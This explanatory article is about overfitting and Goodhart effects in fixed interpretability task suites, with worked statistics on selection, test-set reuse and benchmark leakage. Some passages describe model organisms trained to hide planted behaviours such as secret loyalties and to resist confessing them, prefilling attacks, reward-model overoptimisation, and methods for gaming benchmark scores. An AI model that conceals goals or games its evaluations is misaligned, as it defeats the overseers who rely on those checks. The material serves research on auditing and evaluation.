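# Overfitting and Goodhart effects in fixed task suites for interpretability

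## Fixed task suites for testing interpretability tools

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how that produces its outputs. A task suite is a fixed, public set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare interpretability tools. One task might be to stop a classifier from using gender cues when it predicts a person's occupation. Another might be to find a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a language model. Several research groups have published such suites since late 2024, and developers of new tools now use them to show that one tool works better than another.

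A suite can stop measuring what its makers intended. Developers who test one design after another on the same data tend to keep the designs that happen to suit that data, which statisticians call overfitting. More generally, selecting for a score can weaken the link between the score and the goal behind it. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

### What the tools read

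A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token in the main stream of activations that runs between them. Sometimes a single number is easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron, one unit of the network, whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. But neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for meaning in combinations of numbers.

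A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To detect mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, they collect activations from texts that mention it and texts that do not, then fit a list of weights *w* that separates the two groups. The probe in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a token concerns the concept as sigmoid(*w · x*), where *x* is the token's activation and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

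A probe finds only what somebody has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small additional network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write its basic form as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

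The encoder multiplies the activation *x* by the weights *W_E*, adds the offsets *b_E* and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). Each entry of the resulting list *h* is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, stored as a column of *W_D*. Suppose the token is "Paris". A well-behaved SAE might give a latent for French places the value 4.1, a latent for capital cities the value 2.3, and nearly all the others zero. The decoder scales the directions by those values and adds them up, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

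$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the latents' sizes, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B at L0 values between 80 and 320, so well under one per cent of the dictionary was active on a typical token. The loss above uses the sum of the latents' sizes instead of L0, because a count stays the same when the latents change slightly and so gives the training procedure no slope to follow. But an SAE could lower this penalty without switching off any latents, by halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction. As Barez and colleagues explain,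 designers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions. This is a small Goodhart effect, and it is unusually easy to repair because everyone can see both the proxy and the quantity it replaces.

Tools that search for hidden behaviour need a different kind of test, on a model whose behaviour the testers already know. These tests use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a specific behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes examples such as models that flatter their users and models with a secret geopolitical loyalty. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know the behaviour try to find it.

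Investigators may use black-box tools, which work only through the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which read or change its internals. In prefilling, a black-box tool, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "The thing I was told to hide is", and lets the model continue. Running an SAE on the model's activations and reading descriptions of the most active latents is a white-box method.

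### From reconstruction scores to downstream tasks

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses, so nobody can mark an SAE's dictionary right or wrong. Researchers fell back on what they could compute, chiefly how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. One such score, loss recovered, comes from running the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation:

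$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its error when the activation is set to zero. If the three errors were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE would recover 95 per cent of the loss.

A useless dictionary can still achieve a high figure of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by holding one entry for each activation, but it would explain nothing. Pressure towards sparsity also distorts latents in realistic SAEs. A latent for "starts with S" might miss an arbitrary 5 per cent of the tokens that start with S. If a more specific latent is already active on "snake", leaving the general one off means one fewer active latent.

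Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstruct activations well also recover the true directions behind them. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and L0. In the more realistic of two settings, where some directions occurred far more often than others, the SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the most frequent ones, and the best design recovered 43 per cent. Real activations may be structured differently, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the correct dictionary, even when the data exactly fit the assumptions behind SAEs.

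Researchers dissatisfied with such scores turned to downstream tasks, meaning tasks whose success can be described without mentioning interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reasoned in a 2025 research update that if SAEs were going to serve ambitious purposes later, they should already make something possible that was hard before.

The team tested how well probes detect harmful requests, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent could not fit the training examples, and a probe on about twenty latents fitted them but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. No reconstruction score had predicted this. Smith and colleagues advised the field to put much less effort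 into optimizing reconstruction and sparsity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise called for evaluation on downstream tasks against strong baselines. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reported that by December 2025 the Google DeepMind team measured its progress on "proxy tasks".

Smith and colleagues saw a further use for a downstream task on which SAEs fail: it becomes a yardstick for later SAEs. They cited an experiment on making a model forget dangerous biology, which had started as a one-off study and ended up as a standard score in SAEBench. Four suites now matter most for comparing tools:

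- SAEBench scores SAEs on eight metrics, from reconstruction to practical uses.
- MIB, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares methods for locating the parts of a language model that carry out a task or hold a particular variable.
- AxBench compares ways of detecting a concept in a model and of steering the model's output towards it.
- AuditBench consists of 56 language models with 14 planted behaviours between them, on which an automated investigator tries out different tools.

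### Why a downstream task is still a proxy

When Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) announced *SAEBench*, they called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". Downstream performance tracks usefulness more closely than reconstruction error does, but people want interpretability tools to help with unsolved problems, and a suite can score only problems whose answers its makers know. SAEBench's makers acknowledge that its supervised metrics cover a small subset of the concepts in a language model and so examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

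Restricting a suite to tasks with known answers may also favour some tools over others. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be weak at acting on known concepts but especially good at discovering unknown ones. If they are right, scores on such a suite will understate how useful SAEs are for discovery.

Some downstream tasks also seem easy to score well on. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while restricting either the latents' directions or their patterns of activity to random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 for fully trained ones on classifying text from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact while leaving related facts alone. One of the three restricted versions still leaves room for real learning, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point.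 Even so, such similar scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Barez and colleagues report a similar problem with tools that translate activations into sentences. Other researchers showed that the standard benchmarks for these tools can be solved without access to the internals of the model under study.

The general worry is older than machine learning. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to what became Goodhart's law is in Goodhart's paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", from the volume of a 1975 Sydney conference. Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when people start using it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern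 with popularising it. Strathern's familiar 1997 version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways a score can mislead

People often use "overfitting" and "Goodhart" for any problem with a benchmark, which groups together four separate failures. A check that detects one can miss the others, and some can occur even when no one is trying to raise the score.

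Adaptive overfitting is fitting to the noise in a test set. It happens when researchers use earlier results on the set to guide later choices, then score those choices on the same set. Suppose a team has forty SAE variants, each of which would classify 80 per cent of sentences correctly in the long run. The team scores every variant on the same 200 sentences. Chance will typically shift each score by about three points either way, and if the variants make their mistakes independently, the best score will be near 86 per cent. The team keeps the top scorer and reports 86 per cent, but that variant would score about 80 per cent on 200 new sentences from the same source. Forty variants are also cheap to train. In the discussion under the SAEBench announcement by Can and colleagues, Adam Karvonen estimated that training six modest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B costs about a dollar.

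Testing on new sentences does not help when the task is too narrow to represent its goal. Suppose the goal is a tool that removes any unwanted cue from any classifier, and the only task is to stop a classifier of restaurant reviews from relying on mentions of price. Developers refine their tool until it reliably picks out latents for words like "cheap" and "bill", and its score holds up on a million new reviews. A hospital then applies it to a classifier of medical notes that relies on one clinic's writing style. The tool fails to remove this cue, which runs through the whole text instead of sitting in a few words. The original score had little noise, but it measured only how well the tool removed cues tied to particular words. Mueller and colleagues warn in a footnote that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", and they included less-studied tasks in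 MIB partly for that reason.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when no one has tuned the tool to the tasks. Suppose a group compares its new tool with a plain probe on ten tasks, loses on eight and publishes only the two wins. Every number is accurate, and both wins may well replicate, but readers will get the wrong idea of which tool to use. Choosing a weak baseline has much the same effect as leaving out a task. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the team was misled by its own promising SAE results, which disappeared each time the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

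Artificial targets can be easier than real ones, in which case a suite misleads even its first user. Suppose researchers train a model to recommend a fictional airline by feeding it thousands of articles that describe this habit. An investigator with a white-box tool finds the airline's name throughout the activations within minutes. A commercial model that had come to favour advertisers through ordinary training on user ratings might have no such obvious trace in its activations, so the tool's success on the first model would be weak evidence that it would work on the second. Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar problem while building AuditBench. Many of their models confessed the planted behaviour when asked directly, which a model competently hiding something would be unlikely to do, so the team trained the models further to resist confessing.

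## How selecting for a high score weakens what the score measures

A developer who chooses the tool with the highest score chooses partly for quality and partly for whatever else raised the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put this in one line:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Here *M* is the measured score, *G* is the true quality and ξ is the error, meaning any difference between the two. The error might come from the particular sentences in a test set, a bug in the scoring code or a task that is too narrow for its goal. The harm from selection depends largely on how often very large errors occur.

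### Normal errors

Suppose that quality and error both follow normal distributions (bell curves), that neither depends on the other and that the error averages zero. Expected quality then rises in a straight line with the score, and the slope of that line is the covariance of *G* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance is simply Var(*G*), while the variance of *M* is Var(*G*) + Var(ξ). Writing μ for the average quality gives

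$$E[G \mid M = m] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,(m - \mu)$$

For example, the true quality of a group of SAE designs might average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the score's error might also have a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds 0.70 then reflects higher true quality, so a design that scores 0.76 has an expected quality of 0.73. If the error's standard deviation were only 0.01, the fraction would be 0.8 and the expected quality 0.748.

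Under these assumptions a higher score always predicts higher quality, so selecting for a high score still improves expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same formula and uses it to interpret an experiment. The researchers optimised language models against a learned reward score and graded the results with a second score, which they treated as the true measure of quality. The second score rose at first, then fell while the first kept rising. Independent normal noise cannot produce such a fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or the first score was flawed in some other way.

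Even with normal errors, the score becomes less informative among the best candidates, because designs that pass a high threshold have similar scores but their errors still vary considerably. In the example with equal standard deviations, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all designs and about 0.3 among the top 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation keeps falling towards zero as the threshold rises, but extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends this result to normal errors that depend on quality. The correlation still weakens, but stricter selection raises expected quality as long as quality varies more than the error does.

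### Rare but very large errors

The result changes when large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse one case in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, so doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor. If this factor is about 5.7, errors above any given size average five-thirds of that size.

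Suppose we keep only the designs that score at least 2. A design of quality 0.2 needs an error of at least 1.8 to qualify. Errors that large average 3.0, so these designs score 3.2 on average. A design of quality 0.8 needs an error of at least 1.2. Those errors average 2.0, so these designs score 2.8 on average. Among the designs we keep, the worse ones therefore score higher on average, and score and quality are negatively correlated.

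A score can correlate strongly with quality across all candidates and still be misleading among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when errors follow a power law, a score with a 0.99 correlation with quality can mislead people who keep less than the top 14 per cent. However, if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1.

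Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, ever stricter selection eventually yields candidates no better on average than the whole pool. If errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues caution that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* constructs a case where large errors tend to accompany low quality and selection pushes quality towards its minimum.

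Many interpretability scores have a maximum, which limits their errors, but a bounded score can still behave much like one with unlimited errors. Suppose that one SAE design in a hundred triggers a fault in the scoring rule that adds 0.3 to its score, whatever its quality, while all other errors are around 0.02. A developer who tries ten designs has a 90 per cent chance of never triggering the fault. A developer who tries 300 has a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once, and the winner will then almost certainly be a design that triggered it and is hardly better than one picked at random. The longer search therefore probably produces a worse SAE, despite the higher score.

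### The best of twenty equal variants

Luck alone raises the best score by an amount that depends on the noise and the number of variants. Suppose a team trains 20 variants of an SAE, each with a true score of 0.70, and each measured score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is about 2.9 per cent of the true score, just below the 3 to 6 per cent that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measured for one SAEBench score by repeating it with new random seeds.

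The expected value of the largest of *n* standard normal draws is

$$e_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the bell curve's density and Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) is the probability that the other *n* − 1 draws all fall below *x*. For 20 draws the result is 1.867. The best of the 20 variants therefore has an expected score of 0.70 + 1.867 × 0.02, or about 0.737. That is 0.037 above the truth, although the winner is no better than the other 19.

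| Variants tested | Expected best score | Excess over the true 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.737 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.065 |

For large groups, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an approximation equivalent to $e_n \approx \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{n-0.375}{n+0.25}\right)$. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants but in direct proportion to the noise. Averaging each score over four independent evaluations halves the noise and therefore every figure in the last column. A team that tests 100 variants with four evaluations each can expect an excess of 0.025, which is less than the excess expected from testing ten variants once each.

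Scores on the same sentences usually share some of their error, because an unusually easy set of sentences raises every variant's score. That shared error does not affect which variant scores highest. If the errors of every pair of variants have correlation *r*, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 0.037 to 0.026. The calculation also assumes that the team settled on all 20 variants before seeing any scores. Statisticians have derived separate bounds for developers who use each result to guide the next design.

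Real variants differ in quality, so selecting the highest scorer does some good. If the true quality of the 20 variants had a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner's expected score would be 0.753 and its expected quality 0.726. The team would have found a variant 0.026 better than average but would believe the improvement was twice as large.

### Luck and flaws

The error has two parts, ξ = ε + *B*, where ε is luck with these particular sentences and *B* is the amount the scoring rule wrongly adds for this tool on any sentences of the same kind. Testing on new sentences from the same source changes ε but not *B*, so a variant that won by luck will tend to score lower. A variant that won because of the 0.3 scoring fault will win again, and the team may take the second win as confirmation.

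Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. "Regressional" Goodhart is selecting for noise along with quality, which they regard as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In "extremal" Goodhart, selection leads into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. They give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. "Causal" Goodhart includes raising the score directly, as when a teacher changes pupils' marks. A new exam would not reveal this if the same teacher marked it. In "adversarial" Goodhart, other people or systems exploit or respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals.

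### Higher scores without better explanations

Two older papers show what happens when researchers deliberately raise an interpretability score. Both study an earlier kind of tool, which explains a text classifier's decision by highlighting the words that most influenced it. ERASER, a benchmark for such tools, tests the highlights by deleting words and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. If the classifier is 70 per cent sure that a film review is positive, and 40 per cent sure without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. Sufficiency compares the classifier's confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text.

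In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised both scores without improving the highlights. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words or lacked them. This is fairly easy because texts with missing words look very different from natural ones. They then added a wrapper that sent complete texts to the original classifier. For highlighted words alone, the wrapper reported full confidence in the predicted label, and for texts without those words it reported no confidence in that label.

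On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of a common method, highlighting words by the classifier's attention weights, from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 92.4. Even randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME, the best real method, reached without the wrapper. The detector was trained on the training reviews and the scores came from separate test reviews, so another batch of reviews would have shown the same inflation.

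Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a set of scores designed to catch highlights that merely encode the classifier's answer. EVAL-X asks a separate model, trained on texts with randomly hidden words, to predict the label from the highlights. For each review, Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier had predicted, regardless of how it had reached that decision. The separate model was right 83.7 per cent of the time, against 92.5 per cent for the original classifier. The highlights passed because this drop was smaller than the 10 per cent that Hsia and colleagues had set as the sign of cheating.

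Hsia and colleagues set out to game the scores, but they do not show that developers had done so in practice. Their attack on ERASER required control over both the classifier and the highlights, so a benchmark that fixes the classifier would block it.

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) kept the classifier fixed and optimised only the explanation. They searched for the ranking of words that maximises a combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their search builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On short film-review sentences it scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for a random ranking. They asked why anyone would use a lower-scoring method if the score really represents the quality of an explanation.

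They tested the Goodhart objection in several ways. They first evaluated the search on four related scores that they had not optimised. It came first on one, close to the best on another, and third on a score that one rival maximises by construction. A random ranking won on the fourth, a result they attributed to a defect in that score. When they added noise to the rankings, the search lost its advantage only slightly faster than other methods. They concluded that the results "largely dispel every concern" and recommended the search for practical use.

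In their most informative test, Zhou and Shah randomised the labels and planted words or sentences that a new classifier had to rely on, so the right answers were known. They then checked whether each method ranked the planted words at the top. Across six set-ups, the search tied for first place in two, clearly led in one and fell behind the best method in three. It led where, by their account, the planting matched the way the target score is computed. The search found sensible explanations, so optimising the score did little harm here. But its clear lead on the target score did not carry over to finding the planted words, as expected under *M* = *G* + ξ if part of the gain were error.

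Zhou and Shah also explain why an explanation method can search directly for a high score of this kind. A test of a classifier's accuracy uses correct labels that are hidden from the classifier. Comprehensiveness uses only the text, the classifier and the explanation. The explanation method has all three, so it can compute its own score and search for the maximum. A planted answer prevents this as long as it stays hidden from the method.

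### One description for many latents

A score for SAEs can be exploited in a similar way. Researchers often have a language model write a short description of each latent, then test it with detection scoring, in which a judge, usually another language model, uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that a description can score well without distinguishing its latent from others. For example, "plural nouns" may correctly predict when one latent is active but describe a hundred others equally well.

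McCann examined published descriptions that human experts had written for 722 latents from Gemma-2-2B and a smaller language model, Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1 per cent of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" described 101 latents, although the experts' notes distinguished some of them, such as those active in algebra or in scientific writing. On average, knowing a latent's description narrows the possibilities to the equivalent of about seven equally likely latents.

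Detection scoring cannot measure this overlap because it checks each description against one latent at a time. McCann argues that developers who select descriptions for their detection scores will tend to get generic ones. McCann's proposed remedy is discrimination scoring, in which a judge uses the description to tell a text that activates the latent from one that activates a similar latent instead. A description that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight similar latents and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann has not yet tried it on real descriptions.

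The evidence shows that a Goodhart effect could occur, but not that one has. People wrote these descriptions without optimising any score, and McCann did not test machine-written ones, though he expects them to overlap more. The 82.1 per cent figure may also be unusually high, since the most common descriptions nearly all concern grammatical number or gender. Some of the overlap may be harmless if a model represents the same concept in several layers. The sample counts are also inconsistent, as McCann reports 470 latents from one model and 277 from the other with one duplicate, which would leave 746 instead of 722.

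## What mainstream machine learning has learned about reusing test sets

Thousands of papers in mainstream machine learning report results on the same few public test sets. Models have often scored lower on new data, but their ranking has changed surprisingly little, even though so much reuse could in theory make the scores meaningless.

### Choices fixed in advance and choices guided by scores

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A team can safely take many classifiers into the vault at once, as long as it fixed them all beforehand. For *k* such classifiers and *n* test examples, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any measured error rate is more than ε away from the true one:

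$$\Pr[\text{any estimate is off by more than } \varepsilon] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Hoeffding's inequality supplies the bound for a single classifier, and adding up *k* of these chances supplies the factor *k*. Setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 examples, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

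The bound fails once the team uses earlier scores to design the next classifier. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The organiser hides *n* labels, each 0 or 1, and reports how well every submitted list of labels matches them. The attacker then takes three steps:

1. Submit *k* random lists.
2. Keep the lists that matched at least half of the hidden labels.
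3. Take a majority vote of the kept lists on each label, and submit the result.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. If the hidden labels are coin flips, a normal approximation gives a final score near Φ(√(*k*/π*n*)), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. On any other labels, the method would be right half the time. The table shows the expected scores for 4,000 hidden labels.

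| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% |

Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, but those scores could lead to any of about 2^*k* majority votes, one for each set of lists the attacker might keep. A guarantee has to cover all of them, so 2^*k* replaces *k* inside the logarithm. The possible error grows like √(*k*/*n*) instead of √((log *k*)/*n*).

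An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout (test) examples and 10,000 attributes, none related to the labels. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, built a simple classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations, and tested it on the same holdout set. The classifier scored over 63 per cent, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent.

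### Limiting what a test set reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a holdout set safely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout data. For each classifier that the analyst wants to check, it works as follows:

1. Compute the classifier's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding a little random noise.
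3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus random noise and deduct one from a fixed budget. Once the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

For example, a classifier might score 0.82 on the training set and 0.81 on the holdout set. The analyst would usually receive 0.82, the training score, which she could have computed herself. If another classifier scored 0.90 and 0.80, she would receive roughly 0.80 and use up one unit of the budget. She therefore learns very little about the holdout set except when she has overfitted the training set.

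The number of holdout examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with the square root of the budget. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did carry some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both simulations used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires.

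Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, has the narrower aim of keeping only the best score so far accurate, which is enough for a leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size. If a new classifier's error rate is lower than the best reported one by more than that step, the Ladder reports the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old best. With a step of 0.01 and a reported best of 0.20, the Ladder would report 0.20 for a classifier with an error rate of 0.194, and 0.19 for one with an error rate of 0.187.

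If the step is 0.01, an error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by a full step only about a hundred times, which greatly reduces the number of possible histories a competitor could exploit. With a well-chosen step, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), even if a competitor designs every submission in response to earlier answers. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

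They ran a version of their voting attack against a Ladder that sets its own step size, with 4,000 hidden labels. The Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth, while those of a standard leaderboard quickly became inflated. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on the machine learning competition platform Kaggle, and the resulting rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. But competitors can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a data requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

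Both algorithms need an organiser who withholds the answers, because a developer who has downloaded a task suite with all its answers can compute exact scores as often as she likes.

### Results on new test data

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years. They returned to the original photo sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for the smaller CIFAR-10. They then tested classifiers from about a decade of research on the new images.

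Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 lower for CIFAR-10. Yet the classifiers' ranking hardly changed, and the better ones generally lost less. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If later classifiers had improved mainly by adapting to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

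Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were probably slightly harder. To test this, they built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, selecting images by how many paid labellers agreed that they showed the named object. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet set for the photographs labellers chose most often, but 12 points lower for a selection that imitated the original set. All three sets contained correctly labelled images, so small decisions about data cleaning can affect accuracy more than years of test set reuse.

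This design cannot fully separate the effect of reuse from the effect of harder images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every classifier's score by a similar amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the contest, and scores on the private part determine the winner.

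*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 such competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores closely matched. Even among the top tenth of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public part, differences were typically below one percentage point. These differences were often larger than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting may have occurred, but it had little practical effect.

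The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or non-random splits. One competition had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Another had a public test set of 90 examples.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. They tested eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs per design and a new random data split for each run. In each run they trained the design with 30 random hyperparameter settings, for a total of 36,000 trained models. They then picked the best setting twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its test score.

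Choosing settings by test score raised reported accuracy by an average of about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on RTE, a language task with far fewer examples. When every design received this advantage, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of nearly equal designs swapped places on each of the other two. When only one design received it, 18 of the 40 designs overtook at least one rival. The settings tried were random, and Fregonara and colleagues note that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more.

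### Leaked questions and unequal access

Language models can also score higher on a public test if its questions were in their training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on the popular test GSM8k. Human writers made the new problems match the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was probably no harder.

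Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new test. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size, while the scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more (Spearman's *r*² = 0.36), which suggests partial memorisation. But even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 per cent and still answered more than half of them correctly. Because the drop varied between models, the old test could rank close competitors wrongly.

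Leaks into training data were also one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The company had released this set of software engineering tasks in August 2024, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) also cites flaws in some of the tests that check solutions, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

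Other benchmarks lose their value because the scores of leading models become too close to tell apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found this in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, and more often in older ones. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference.

Unequal access can distort a ranking even when users keep supplying new questions. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best score inflates a company's result even if its models are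 no better, just as it does when choosing among twenty equally good SAEs.

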